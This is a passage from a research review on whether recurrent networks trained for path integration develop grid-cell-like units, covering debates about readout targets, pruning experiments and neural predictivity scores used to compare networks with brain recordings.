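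The calculation also shows that whoever chooses the widths sets the spacing. Doubling both widths leaves the formula in u unchanged, so k halves and the spacing doubles to about 1.8 m, which barely fits into the arena. The *Neuron* article lists widths of 20 and 40 cm, which give about 1.5 m by the same arithmetic. The spacing in a real network will differ somewhat from these figures because only certain waves fit between the walls.

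The target needed the right frequencies to produce lattices, but those frequencies were not enough. Schaeffer and colleagues varied the relative heights of the two Gaussians while keeping the widths at good values. The theory predicts lattices only if the strongest frequencies form a ring large enough for at least one full wave to fit into the arena, which holds over less than a tenfold range of height ratios. No lattices appeared outside that range, as predicted, but most networks within it had grid scores no better than those of filtered noise. In a denser search of 1,086 runs within the range, only one run did at least as well as the softmax target. Its target had a centre 3.57 times as tall as its surround, and two other runs with identical settings but different random seeds failed. That ratio is close to 4, which gives the two Gaussians equal volume at these widths, as in the target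 the code had already been using.

### One module, and place cells that are too tidy

Even with the softmax target, modest changes to its width could make the grids disappear, although the networks still tracked position well.

When grids did appear, nearly every network had a single spacing, whereas an animal has several modules with different spacings. The spacing rose steadily with the width of the target, as the calculation above suggests. To imitate a set of modules, Schaeffer and colleagues trained separate networks on a range of target widths. The ratios between neighbouring spacings were closer to 1 than to the roughly 1.4 found in rodents. These results weaken one of the more striking resemblances in the earlier work, between the spacings in Banino and colleagues' network and those of the brain's modules. The network does not predict the brain's spacings if the researcher's choice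 of target sets its own.

The simulated place cells were also much more uniform than real ones. Each had one field, all the fields were the same size, and they covered the arena evenly. Real place cells often have several fields of different sizes, and as a population they over-represent walls, landmarks and places where the animal finds rewards. Real place cells also lack the negative surround. Schaeffer and colleagues took the settings that had produced the best grids and gave each simulated place cell four fields on average, with widths drawn at random from between 6 cm and 1 m. Position error remained low, but the grids disappeared.

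This is a serious problem for the idea that grid cells arise because they feed into place cells. But the experiment changed the number and size of the fields together, and a field 1 m wide takes up much of a 2.2 m arena. It shows that the grids disappear when both vary a lot, but not how much variation that takes.

### One lattice, many possible objectives

Schaeffer and colleagues draw a general lesson from these results about inferring what a system is for from what its units look like.

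Many objectives can lead to the same solution. Hexagonal firing patterns occur in recurrent networks that path integrate, in the Stanford group's one-layer network, which does not path integrate, and in attractor models whose connections a theorist chose by hand. Someone who found units with these patterns in an unfamiliar system could not tell from the units alone which objective had produced them.

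One objective can also have many solutions. Most of the 11,000 networks could track position to within 10 cm without grids. A researcher who had correctly guessed that the entorhinal cortex evolved for path integration, and then trained networks on that task, would probably not have predicted grid cells. A brain's solution depends on its energy supply, the number of neurons available, what other regions do with the signal and the accidents of evolution, while a network's depends on its architecture and training procedure. There is no general reason to expect these two sets of constraints to lead to the same solution.

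On this view, trained networks can still be useful models of the brain if the two are compared at the right level. Schaeffer and colleagues give the example of finding ripe apples in colour photographs. Any system that does this well must have some internal signal for round red objects, so it is reasonable to expect one in both a brain and a network. The task puts far less constraint on how individual cells share that signal, since a few necessary quantities can be spread over thousands of cells in countless ways. The grid-cell studies made their claims about individual cells, where a match is least likely to follow from the task.

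The same caution applies to an AI system whose training is poorly documented. Finding grid-like units would be a reason to look for a two-dimensional quantity that the system represents, such as its location. It would not show whether the system was trained to track that quantity, let alone how the system uses it.

### What the defenders answered

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied within months in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022). According to their critics' later summary, they read the criticism as an accusation of undisclosed fine-tuning and answered that their theory already explained the supposedly damaging results.

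They had a good case on the second point, because the theory states which conditions lead to square, irregular or hexagonal maps and implies that an equal-height target should fail. A theory that specifies when an effect will be absent is worth more than a collection of networks that happened to show it. The *Neuron* article also discloses the role of the target. Its first-page summary calls centre-surround outputs essential, and its discussion lists them as one of two biological constraints that the authors added.

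The same first page also shows what annoyed the critics. Its highlights mention only that networks trained to path integrate with nonnegative firing develop hexagonal grid cells, and its abstract attributes the grids to path integration under "simple biologically plausible constraints". The body of the article supports the second claim, but someone who read only the highlights and abstract would conclude something close to the first.

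Sensitivity to settings is not a decisive objection. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, a review of two decades of theory, call the fine-tuning interesting but clearly not fatal, because the brain could use the parameters that work. Evolution has had a long time to find them. But this defence needs some evidence that the brain does use them, and the evidence counts against the centre-surround target. They regard this as a more existential threat to the theory, since plain Gaussians fit hippocampal place cells better than centre-surround targets do, and more realistic targets fail to produce grids.

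Sorscher and colleagues interpret the surround differently. In their networks, the grid-like units excite the place cells for the current location and inhibit those for nearby locations. So the surround describes the input to place cells, which could be negative, unlike a firing rate. The surround would then be a prediction about the wiring between the two regions. Dorrell and Whittington consider this prediction potentially interesting but know of no evidence that this link exists.

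### Gaussian targets and dropout

The argument then narrowed to whether plain Gaussian targets can produce lattices. If they could, the awkward surround would be unnecessary, and a much wider range of targets would work. The defenders released new code in which Gaussian targets produced lattices, though square ones.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) examined that code in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. It used an architecture like DeepMind's, with 50% dropout in the layer after the LSTM, rather than the simple recurrent network behind the Stanford group's main results. The lattices appeared in that layer but not in the recurrent units, which do the path integration. When Schaeffer and colleagues reduced or removed the dropout, the lattices disappeared and position tracking was no worse. A lower learning rate or a different optimiser also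 removed the lattices. The effect of dropout is not very surprising, since it had mattered in the DeepMind study too.

The critics also trained the simple recurrent network on Gaussian targets with widths from 5 to 50 cm, in steps of 2.5 cm. They tried both ReLU units, for which the theory predicts hexagonal lattices, and tanh units, for which it predicts square ones. Neither kind of network did better than filtered noise, the same comparison the Stanford group had used against DeepMind.

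Other researchers had reached a compatible result. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells*, obtained hexagonal lattices from Gaussian targets by adding a further requirement. If v(x) is the list of unit activities at location x, then a small step Δx in any direction should change the activity by an amount proportional to the length of the step:

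‖v(x + Δx) − v(x)‖ ≈ s‖Δx‖,

where s is a scaling factor. This condition, called conformal isometry, makes the activity a faithful local map of the floor. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, networks that Xu's group trained on Gaussian targets without the condition did not develop lattices. Here the extra ingredient is at least explicit, and it has a plausible purpose, because a code that changes at the same rate in every direction resists noise equally well in every direction. Xu's group had divided its 1,800 units into 150 modules in advance, however, so the network could not show why modules exist.

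The two sides disagreed about target width partly because they had tested different ranges. The defenders had reported that the softmax target was robust, but only over widths of 11 to 13 cm, while the critics had tested 8 to 20 cm. The defenders had also used larger networks, with 4,096 units instead of 1,024, so Schaeffer and colleagues repeated their wider search at the larger size and found that the grids were still highly sensitive to the width.

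The rejoinder raised two further problems with the theory itself. The first is that nonnegative activity did not favour hexagons as cleanly as the theory predicts. Replacing tanh with ReLU raised the networks' scores for hexagonal symmetry, but raised those for square symmetry even more, and both kinds of unit appeared in the same networks. Schaeffer and colleagues had trained these networks 20 times as long as the *Neuron* article did, so too little training cannot explain this.

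The other problem is that parts of the mathematics assume that the rate maps of different units are orthogonal, meaning they do not overlap. Grid cells in a real module overlap heavily because many have nearly the same phase. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that, with thousands of units, the assumption would also imply on the order of hundreds of different spacings, whereas rodents are thought to have four to eight modules.

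By this stage the two groups disagreed less about what the networks do than about how to describe it. Neither group's experiments support the claim that path integration alone produces grids. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the "unified theory" is a theory of the frequencies in the targets, which seems a fair description of where the hexagons come from.

### Constraints that are enough

Grid cells may still play a role in path integration. The case for this does not rest on trained networks, since much of the evidence comes from animals. Dorrell and Whittington cite an experiment in which removing a type of glutamate receptor from the entorhinal cortex and neighbouring regions in mice disrupted grid cells, spared other spatial cells and impaired path integration. They consider the behavioural evidence specific and strong. Sorscher and colleagues cite the same experiment as an example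 of how hard it is to disturb grid cells without disturbing their neighbours, so its interpretation is not settled.

According to the review, networks that only encode position can develop hexagonal rate maps, but the lattices tend to fall into two groups rotated by 30° relative to each other. When the network must also path integrate, the lattices share one orientation, as they do in a real module.

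Dorrell and Whittington explain why. Suppose every cell in a module has the same lattice, shifted by a different amount. If a given cell is active and the animal takes one step north, the next cell to become active is always the one whose lattice lies one step further north, wherever in the room the animal is. A fixed set of connections can therefore update the encoded position. If the lattices were rotated relative to each other, the correct next cell would depend on the animal's location, and the network would have to learn a separate rule for each part of the room. But the shared lattice is a poor design for encoding position alone, because two places that look the same to one cell look the same to every cell in its module.

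Having several modules removes this ambiguity, but only if a downstream neuron can combine their activity. Because each cell is active at many places, the neuron can recognise a single place only by responding when particular cells in several modules are active together, and not when only some of them are. A weighted sum cannot do this in general, so the decoding must be nonlinear. This added complexity allows the cells to label many more places. With one cell per place, 20 on-off cells can label 20 places, whereas combinations of the same cells could in principle label about a million.

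This explains why so many trained networks stop at one module. Their readout is a weighted sum, or their objective behaves like one, so training keeps rewarding further separation between positions whose codes are already easy to distinguish. Dorrell and Whittington's alternative stops rewarding separation once two positions' codes are far enough apart, so training concentrates on the positions that are still hard to distinguish. They computed the best nonnegative code, with total activity held fixed, under each combination of conditions. With fewer neurons than positions, the results were as follows.

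| Objective | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | place cells with one field | one module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | place cells with several scattered fields | several modules of grid cells |

If there are more neurons than positions, ordinary place cells are best in all four cases. Grid cells are thus a solution to a shortage of neurons. The review's answer to its title question is that grid cells encode position accurately in a nonlinearly decodable form and support path integration, all within biological limits such as low and nonnegative firing rates.

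This is a clear version of the second claim, and a better one than the claim about centre-surround targets, because each constraint has a purpose apart from producing grids. It is also the view of two researchers who helped develop it. They know of only two models in which several aligned modules emerge as the best solution. One is from their own earlier work with colleagues. For the other, Schaeffer, Fiete and colleagues trained a network in 2023 without position targets, using objectives that spread out its activity patterns and kept changes in its activity proportional to distance moved. Both models use the nonlinear objective that Dorrell's group proposed. Critics of the earlier networks adopted this objective, which is some sign of convergence, and the review thanks Sorscher, Khona and Schaeffer for reading drafts.

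The account is still incomplete. The two successful models use a different set of connections for each movement, which leaves no role for the conjunctive cells that respond to both location and heading. Standard recurrent networks could have such cells, but they usually produce only one module, and they appear to path integrate differently from the brain. Dorrell and Whittington acknowledge that no model reproduces all the main features of the system, and that it is unclear exactly which constraints are necessary.

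### Grid cells from predicting sensory input

*A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields* (Wang, Morris and colleagues, May 2026) adds another possible objective. Its network has to predict what a simulated animal will sense next from the animal's turning, its speed, and a noisy, partly masked version of what it senses now. The network never receives position as a target in any form. Nearby locations produce similar sensations.

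The network has 2,048 units. Half receive the sensory and motion signals directly, and the rest receive only the activity of other units. Two constraints come from biology. Each unit is either excitatory or inhibitory in all its outgoing connections, a regularity of real neurons known as Dale's law. The units also have no adjustable bias, a constant that would let the network reduce activity without inhibition.

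Wang and colleagues counted 307 place-like units and 58 grid-like units in the trained network. Most of the grid-like units received no direct input. Place-like units appeared first, as place cells do in young rats. Because training produced the place-like units, nobody had to choose their shape, which addresses the main complaint about the earlier networks.

The grid-like units again depended heavily on the constraints. Without Dale's law their number dropped from 58 to 3, and with adjustable biases it dropped to zero, although place-like units still formed. Grids still appeared without the motion signal. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network can infer movement from changes in its sensory input, so it may still be doing something like path integration. But the result makes it harder to say that a network has grid cells because it was trained to add up its own movements.

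The grid-like units are a less reliable result than the place-like ones. Ten networks that differed only in their random seed averaged 30 grid-like units (standard deviation 19) and 299 place-like units (standard deviation 5). The threshold for a grid-like unit was a score of 0.3, far below the 0.8 in the No Free Lunch comparison. For a wider test of 1,000 combinations of noise, masking and memory decay, Wang and colleagues lowered it to 0.1, a level that smooth random maps might also reach. The network also has only one module. A further test could check whether the smoothness of the simulated sensations sets the grid spacing, as the width of the target did in the earlier networks.

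Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that trained networks should meet the standard set by hand-built attractor models, which made several predictions that experimenters later confirmed. Wang and colleagues use their model to make two predictions. The first is that place fields will stay where they were when an experimenter inserts walls that turn an open room into a zigzag maze, a change known to break grid maps into separate pieces for each corridor. The second is that when an experimenter removes a wall between two rooms, the two grid maps will merge into one lattice and the place fields will again stay where they were.

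## What the grid-like units do inside the network

The dispute over readout targets is about where grid-like units come from, which is a separate question from what they do in the network. Neuroscientists widely believe that grid cells support path integration, so anyone who finds grid-like units in a network that tracks position has a ready explanation of how the network works. This is a favourable case for the idea that brain-like networks are easier to interpret, because the cell type is famous and the network performs the task the cell is thought to serve.

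Researchers can test this explanation by checking whether removing the grid-like units impairs tracking more than removing the same number of other units, as it should if the grid-like units do the tracking.

### Removing the most grid-like units

Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023), in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells are responsible for path integration*, ran this check on the Stanford group's recurrent network, which has 4,096 recurrent units and softmax place-cell targets. They trained it in three square environments at once, all the same size but each with its own random arrangement of simulated place cells. The different arrangements imitate remapping, the change in place cells' preferred locations when an animal enters a different room.

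After training, Schøyen and colleagues sorted the active units into 18 clusters by the rotational symmetry of their rate maps. Units in three of the clusters resembled band cells, which fire in parallel stripes across the floor. The stripes in the three clusters lay at roughly 60° to one another, so the researchers merged the clusters by hand into one group of 604 units. They called these units toroidal cells because the group's joint activity formed a torus (a doughnut shape), like the activity of the brain's grid modules.

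The comparison group was the 604 units with the highest grid scores across the three environments. Only 56 units belonged to both groups, but two random groups of that size would share about 89. The shortfall is larger if we count only active units, since 954 of the 4,096 units were silent everywhere and could hardly have qualified for either group. Chance would then give an overlap of about 116. Some of the shortfall follows from the definitions, because a striped map doesn't match itself after a 60° turn and so gets a low grid score.

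Schøyen and colleagues then silenced units ten at a time by setting all their incoming connections to zero, and measured the position error at the end of a 20-step walk. They repeated each experiment 30 times. Removing grid-like units increased the error about as much as removing random units did. Removing toroidal units increased it much faster, and once 200 were gone the network could barely path integrate.

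The random samples came from all 4,096 units, so nearly a quarter of each sample was already inactive. Pruning the grid-like units therefore removed more active units than random pruning did, but caused about the same damage.

Schøyen and colleagues conclude that the torus itself performs path integration. Their pruning supports a slightly weaker claim, that the network needs these units. The torus broke down when they removed 200 toroidal units and survived when they removed 200 random ones. But they computed the torus from rate maps, which would blur in any network that no longer tracked its position accurately, so the breakdown could be a result of the failure rather than its cause. Two other clusters, containing units that resemble border cells, also markedly affected the error, but Schøyen and colleagues set them aside because they contained few units.

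Errors in path integration accumulate because each position estimate builds on the last. Damage to the units that do the integrating should therefore produce an error that grows during the walk. But with 100 grid-like units removed, the error stayed almost level over the 20 steps. Schøyen and colleagues suggest that these units help translate the network's position estimate into place-cell activity, which is the same job at every step. This fits the Stanford group's theory that hexagonal maps arise because they are good for reproducing the targets.

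Earlier results had suggested that a unit's resemblance to a grid cell is a poor guide to its importance. Silencing such units in Banino and colleagues' maze-running agent had a modest effect. As Schøyen and colleagues point out, Nayebi and colleagues, a group that included Sorscher and Mel, also found in 2021 that grid-like units were relatively unimportant under pruning.

### How stripes can track position

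It may seem odd that striped units could track a position in two dimensions. Consider a set of band cells that share a spacing and orientation but have different phases. Together they show how far across the stripes the animal is, though not how far along them. To keep this information current, the network only needs the part of the animal's velocity that points across the stripes:

φ(t + Δt) = φ(t) + (v · n)Δt / d,

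where φ is the position within one cycle of stripes (a fraction from 0 to 1, starting again at 0 after each full cycle), v is the velocity, n is an arrow of length 1 pointing across the stripes, and d is their spacing.

Suppose that two sets of stripes both have a spacing of 0.8 m, and that n points east for one set and 60° north of east for the other. When an animal walks 0.2 m east, the first φ advances by 0.25 and the second by 0.125. If it then walks 0.2 m north, the first stays the same and the second advances by about 0.22. The two values together determine the animal's location, except that the same pair recurs at the points of a lattice. Because each value returns to its starting point after a full cycle, the possible pairs form a torus, even though no unit involved has a hexagonal map.

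A third set of stripes, for which n points 120° north of east, adds no new information about position, because its φ is always the difference between the other two. But it makes hexagons possible, because a unit that adds suitable input from all three sets has the sum-of-three-waves map theorists use to describe an ideal grid cell. Grid-like units could therefore receive a position estimate that striped units have already computed.

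Chu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unfolding the Black Box of Recurrent Neural Networks for Path Integration*, found a similar arrangement in a trained network. They grouped its units by their receptive fields (the locations at which each unit responds), pruned the connections between groups to trace the flow of information, and analysed each group's dynamics as an attractor. Velocity signals go first to the band cells. Band and grid cells then carry out path integration together, and the grid cells output the location. Chu and colleagues based a model of a brain circuit on this arrangement, in which band cells form one-dimensional attractors and support the grid cells downstream.

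Dorrell and Whittington, who find this explanation elegant, read the network as splitting one two-dimensional problem into two one-dimensional ones. Two separate populations of units each use a ring attractor to integrate movement along one direction. Neuroscientists have confirmed this type of circuit in the fruit fly's sense of direction. The network then combines the stripes into hexagonal maps because its training objective rewards hexagonal maps.

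### Whether the grid-like units help

Schøyen's and Chu's groups both argue that band-like units play the main role in turning movement into a new position estimate, but they disagree about what the grid-like units do.

| Account | What updates the position estimate | What the grid units do |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-built attractor models | conjunctive cells, which shift the activity of the grid cells | hold the position estimate |
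| Schøyen and colleagues | band-like toroidal units | perhaps help to produce the place-cell output |
| Chu and colleagues | band cells, working with grid cells | take part in the update and output the location |

If grid cells provide the network's output, as Chu and colleagues conclude, removing them should impair its performance. Different pruning methods may explain some of the disagreement. A network with thousands of units can lose many units from one group and still function if the rest carry the same signal. But cutting the connections between two groups can remove all the paths between them at once, including the redundant ones.

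The effect of removing units also depends on how many are removed. In *Not so griddy*, Redman, Acosta and colleagues (2024) trained five networks of the Stanford type and removed the units that scored highest as grid, border or band cells. Removing the top 5% by grid score, about 205 units, did not do significantly more damage than removing random units. Removing 10% or more did, so the grid-like units did contribute in these networks. For band-like and border-like units, removing the top 5% was already significantly more damaging than removing random units.

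Even this result may overstate what the grid-like units do. Redman and colleagues observed that the units with the highest band scores in these networks often had some grid structure too, so removing the top quarter of units by grid score could also remove units that were integrating movement as band cells. Because units are grid-like or band-like to different degrees, the result of a pruning experiment depends on the cutoff the experimenter chooses.

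A network can also path integrate without grid-like units. In *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues (2025) trained a network to path integrate in six environments of different shapes. They estimated its position from the locations where its output units were most active, rather than giving it place cells to imitate. The output units came to resemble place cells and the recurrent units mostly border cells, with no grid-like units among them. In open arenas, the centres of the place fields formed a hexagonal lattice, but no single unit's map showed one.

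### Grid cells in animals

In the hand-built models, the grid cells' activity is the position estimate, so removing the cells would remove the estimate. *Accurate Path Integration in Continuous Attractor Network Models of Grid Cells* (Burak and Fiete, 2009) showed that such a model can produce regular triangular grids from velocity and heading alone. Earlier models accumulated errors so quickly that they would have needed frequent correction from landmarks.

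These models also use conjunctive cells, which combine a grid pattern with a preferred heading. *Continuous Attractor Network Model for Conjunctive Position-by-Velocity Tuning of Grid Cells* (Si, Romani and Tsodyks, 2014) extends the idea to the animal's speed, which also affects grid cells in the deeper layers of the entorhinal cortex. The network still path integrated reliably with random disturbances to its recurrent connections.

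In the models, conjunctive cells shift the grid cells' activity through off-centre connections, and there is evidence for such connections in the brain. Dorrell and Whittington report that Vollan and colleagues estimated the brain's connections from when neurons fired and found the predicted pattern. This evidence is much more specific than a resemblance between rate maps, because it concerns the step that turns movement into a change of position.

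No trained network is known to path integrate with conjunctive grid cells in this way. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that the brain and standard trained networks seem to use fundamentally different mechanisms, and leave the discrepancy as an open problem. The brain may use stripes too, since neuroscientists have reported band cells in the entorhinal cortex. But the measured wiring supports the conjunctive mechanism, and Chu's circuit model still lacks such evidence.

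The behavioural evidence that animals need grid cells to path integrate is weaker than Dorrell and Whittington first claimed. Besides the receptor experiment in mice, they cite studies in which damage to the entorhinal cortex impaired path integration, and studies linking disrupted grid cells to Alzheimer's disease. Referees for the journal *eLife* objected that path integration is hard to isolate in rodents and that the receptor experiment can be interpreted in other ways. They also noted that animals can path integrate to some extent in large or three-dimensional spaces, where their grids are disrupted. Dorrell and Whittington agreed that they had overstated the case and promised to moderate it, but still think the evidence as a whole points to path integration.

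One remaining argument that grid cells perform path integration is that networks trained on the task develop them. The pruning experiments weaken this argument, because the band-like units in those networks seem to do most of the integrating. One referee suggested that grid maps in the brain might reflect the result of path integration performed elsewhere. The trained networks look more like this than like the hand-built models.

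Recordings from mice suggest that grid cells do follow an animal's movements. In *Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation despite switching reference frames*, Peng, Throm and colleagues (2025) trained 17 mice to leave a home base, find a lever in a random place, press it and return for food, sometimes in complete darkness. They identified 931 grid cells while the mice foraged freely. During the homing task, the cells' regular lattices disappeared from the rate maps. On the way home in the dark, the cells' firing depended mainly on distance from the lever, which suggests that each lattice had shifted to a new reference point mid-trip. Averaging over many trips, with the lever in different places, would blur such a lattice.

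The relationships between cells were much more stable. Pairs of grid cells that fired together during foraging also tended to fire together in the dark, with a correlation of 0.89 between the two conditions. The direction of movement encoded by the cells gradually drifted, and the drift predicted which way the mouse would head for home. This link to behavior is better evidence that the cells play a role in navigation than a lattice recorded during foraging, but Peng and colleagues did not disturb the cells, so it does not establish that the mice relied on them.

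Schøyen and colleagues propose repeating their network experiment in animals, silencing one cell type at a time and testing path integration. If silencing had no effect, the result would be hard to interpret, because other neurons might have taken over. They suggest measuring performance repeatedly, since an error that rises and then falls would be a sign that this had happened.

### From a label to a test

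Methods and theory from neuroscience helped researchers understand these networks. Schøyen and colleagues used the analysis that revealed a torus in the rat brain to find the units that mattered most in their comparison, and Chu's group used attractor theory to explain how such units could work. The label "grid cell" was a less helpful guide to function, because removing the units it describes harmed position tracking only slightly more than removing random units did.

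It is unclear whether the toroidal units should be called band cells or grid cells. Their rate maps look like those of band cells, but as a group they behave more like the brain's grid cells than the units with high grid scores do. Their joint activity kept its toroidal shape in all three environments, and the whole pattern mostly shifted together from one environment to another while its orientation changed by less than 2° on average. Real grid cells can shift in the same way when a room's context changes but its shape does not. The units with high grid scores also shifted together to some extent, but their joint activity formed no simple shape. The toroidal units' resemblance to grid cells as a group also has limits, because the network failed to find a general solution when Schøyen and colleagues trained it in 10 or 50 environments.

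A label borrowed from neuroscience is most useful when it leads to a prediction that could fail. The same rate maps are compatible with units that integrate movement and with units that help to read out the position, but the two roles predict different effects when the units are removed. If the units integrate movement, removing them should cause an error that grows over time and is larger than the error from removing the same number of active units at random. If they help to read out the position, the error should be steadier.

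The units a network relies on may also have no familiar label. Redman and colleagues trained further networks to track two moving agents at once. These networks had weaker grid-like units, and removing them did no more damage than removing random units, even when 25% of units were removed. The networks' activity also showed no clear sign of a torus, yet they could still track a single agent to within 10 cm. Redman and colleagues then plotted each unit's activity against the position of one agent relative to the other, instead of against location in the room, and found that some units responded strongly when the agents were close together. Removing the units that carried the most information about relative position did significantly more damage than removing random units at every level tested. Redman and colleagues predict that the entorhinal cortex contains similar neurons, separate from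 its grid cells.

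## Predicting brain recordings from network activity

Neural predictivity measures how well all the units in a layer, suitably weighted, predict a set of brain recordings, whereas rate maps and pruning deal with units one at a time or in groups. Researchers use it more than any other measure to rank networks as models of the brain, so much of the case for calling an AI system brain-like depends on what a high score means.

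### How the score is computed

*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for a widely used test based on the inferotemporal (IT) cortex of macaques.

1. Experimenters show monkeys 3,200 images of objects and record from 168 sites in IT.
2. The same images go through the network, and a program stores the activity of one layer, which the researchers have chosen to stand for IT.
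3. The program divides the images into ten parts and fits a regression on nine of them. A layer can have more units than there are images, so the regression first compresses the layer's activity into 25 weighted sums that vary with the recordings. It then predicts each site from those.
4. The program predicts the responses to the remaining tenth, correlates prediction with recording at each site, and takes the median over sites. Each tenth has its turn, and the program averages the ten results.
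5. It divides this average by the noise ceiling, which is 0.82 for these recordings. A network with an average of 0.50 therefore scores 0.61.

The noise ceiling is the correlation that a perfect model would reach. A neuron's response to an image varies from one viewing to the next, and no model can predict the random part. Suppose the repeatable part of the response has variance S across images, the random part has variance N, and the experimenters average over n viewings. In the standard account, which Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026) give in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*,

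ceiling = √(S / (S + N/n)).

If the noise has four times the variance of the signal and the animal sees each image ten times, the ceiling is √(1/1.4), or about 0.85.

Nobody can observe S directly, so researchers often split the viewings at random into two halves, average each half and correlate the averages. If that correlation is r, the estimated ceiling is √(2r/(1 + r)). In the example r would be about 0.56, which gives 0.85 again. The square root is easy to forget because 2r/(1 + r) is itself a common measure of reliability. Without it the ceiling drops to 0.71, and a model with a raw correlation of 0.51 scores 0.71 instead of 0.60. Maier and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by van Bree and colleagues, which showed that this confusion can inflate scores. Their own analysis found that even the correct estimators come out too low in some settings, for instance when the viewings come from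 different people whose brains respond differently. This also makes every network look closer to the brain than it is.

### Yamins and Brain-Score

The method became popular after 2014, when Daniel Yamins and colleagues reported that networks trained to recognise objects predicted neural responses in the macaque visual cortex, with later layers corresponding to inferior temporal (IT) cortex. The finding was especially influential because, as Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) recall in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, a network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict them. This suggested that the objective of recognising objects had shaped this part of the brain. Networks trained without any labels later did well too, which weakened the inference from score to objective. Hexagonal grids in a network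 that did no path integration had weakened a similar inference about grid cells.

Martin Schrimpf began Brain-Score as a doctoral project at MIT and introduced it with colleagues in 2018 as a standard set of tests for comparing networks. According to MIT Quest's *Brain-Score* page, researchers now upload vision and language models to the platform, which compares them with neural activity and human choices across dozens of datasets. For each brain region, the benchmark uses only the model layer that matches best. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) points out that this does not show how the other layers correspond to the brain.

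The overall ranking is hard to interpret because it averages tests whose results often disagree. *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) compared 69 of the platform's metrics across 80 vision models and found an average correlation of only 0.198 between metrics. Behavioural tests accounted for 95% of the variance in the overall score and neural predictivity for 33%. A network's overall rank therefore depends more on how humanlike its choices are than on how well it predicts neural activity.

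A different problem with the neural scores is that they no longer separate models well. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) found that networks with the same architecture and training data tend to score about the same. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) reports that even quite diverse models look equivalent when compared with fMRI recordings of people watching short videos. It proposes a stricter test, which requires a layer matched to a visual region to reproduce that region's characteristic pattern of similarity to the other regions. These patterns are very stable from person to person, but even top-ranked models often fail to reproduce them.

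### The entorhinal puzzle

In 2021, Aran Nayebi and colleagues used regression to compare path-integrating networks with the entorhinal cortex of mice. They predicted the rate maps of one mouse's cells, first from the cells of other mice and then from the units of a network. They used the accuracy of the predictions from other mice in place of the noise ceiling. The best networks reached nearly 100% of that accuracy, and Nayebi and colleagues concluded that these networks were excellent models of the region.

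Yet Schaeffer and colleagues had found few grid cells in networks of this kind, and those they found usually shared a single spacing. They could not examine the analysis because its code was not public. They suggested that the networks scored well because their activity had a high effective dimension, which gave the regression more independent patterns to combine when predicting the recordings.

Effective dimension measures how many independent directions a layer's activity varies along. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the layer's principal directions, the usual measure is the participation ratio,

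(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Two layers with four directions and the same total variance can differ considerably:

- variances 7, 1, 1, 1: 10² / (49 + 1 + 1 + 1) ≈ 1.9
- variances 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5: 10² / (4 × 6.25) = 4

A regression can only make predictions from patterns in the network's activity. The second layer has four equally strong patterns and the first has mostly one, so the second is more likely to fit an arbitrary neuron, whatever the patterns represent.

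To test the idea, Schaeffer and colleagues trained five recurrent architectures five times each and compared their average participation ratios with the scores that Nayebi's group had published. Architectures with a higher effective dimension had higher scores. Five architectures are very few, and they warned that the correlation was not yet strong evidence. They also predicted the same pattern in other species and senses, and two other groups reported it while the paper was under review. Elmoznino and Bonner found it in networks that predicted activity in the macaque IT cortex, and Tuckute and colleagues found it in networks that predicted fMRI recordings from the human auditory cortex. In their 2023 follow-up, Schaeffer and colleagues write that in all three cases the score rises roughly with the logarithm of the effective dimension, so each doubling of the dimension adds about the same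 amount to the score.

This explanation also fits the finding by Sorscher's group that random maps with the right spatial correlations predicted rat recordings about as well as a trained network did. But part of the puzzle may have a simpler answer. Grid cells are a minority in the entorhinal cortex, so a network could predict most of the region's cells well without having good grid cells of its own. A high score over the whole population would then be accurate, but it wouldn't be evidence about grid cells.

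### Testing the dimension explanation

Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, worked out what else a good prediction depends on. They split the regression's error into one term for each principal direction of the network's activity:

error = W₁E₁ + W₂E₂ + …

W is the share of the neurons' response that lies along a direction. E is how much of that share the regression fails to learn from its training images, and it depends only on the variances and the number of images. Apart from a factor common to all directions,

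Eᵢ = 1 / (1 + pλᵢ/κ)²,

where p is the number of training images and κ is a constant for the whole layer. If pλ is nine times κ, only 1% of the share remains unlearned, but if the two are equal, 25% does. The participation ratio reflects the variances and ignores W entirely. A network could have a high effective dimension and still predict badly if the neurons' responses lay mostly along its weak directions.

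Canatar and colleagues compared the formula with actual regressions for 32 vision networks, at 516 stages in total. It predicted the errors almost perfectly in IT and in V4, an intermediate visual area (R² = 0.97), and nearly as well in the early areas V1 and V2 (0.90). They then calculated the error for hypothetical layers that combined the variances of a network's first stage with the W values of its last, and the reverse. For V1, the source of the W values made little difference, and the first stage's variances gave the lower error. For IT, the last stage's W values accounted for much of the reduction in error. Training also improved predictions of IT because it aligned the network's directions more closely with the neurons' responses.

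The dimension account is therefore incomplete, at least for IT, where a good score carries some information about what a network represents. But Canatar and colleagues also found that several quite different geometries could give equally low errors. Schaeffer and colleagues emphasise that, under the same theory, high scores require only certain statistical relations between network and brain, which can hold without any shared mechanism. Canatar and colleagues studied only visual areas, so their results do not settle the entorhinal case.

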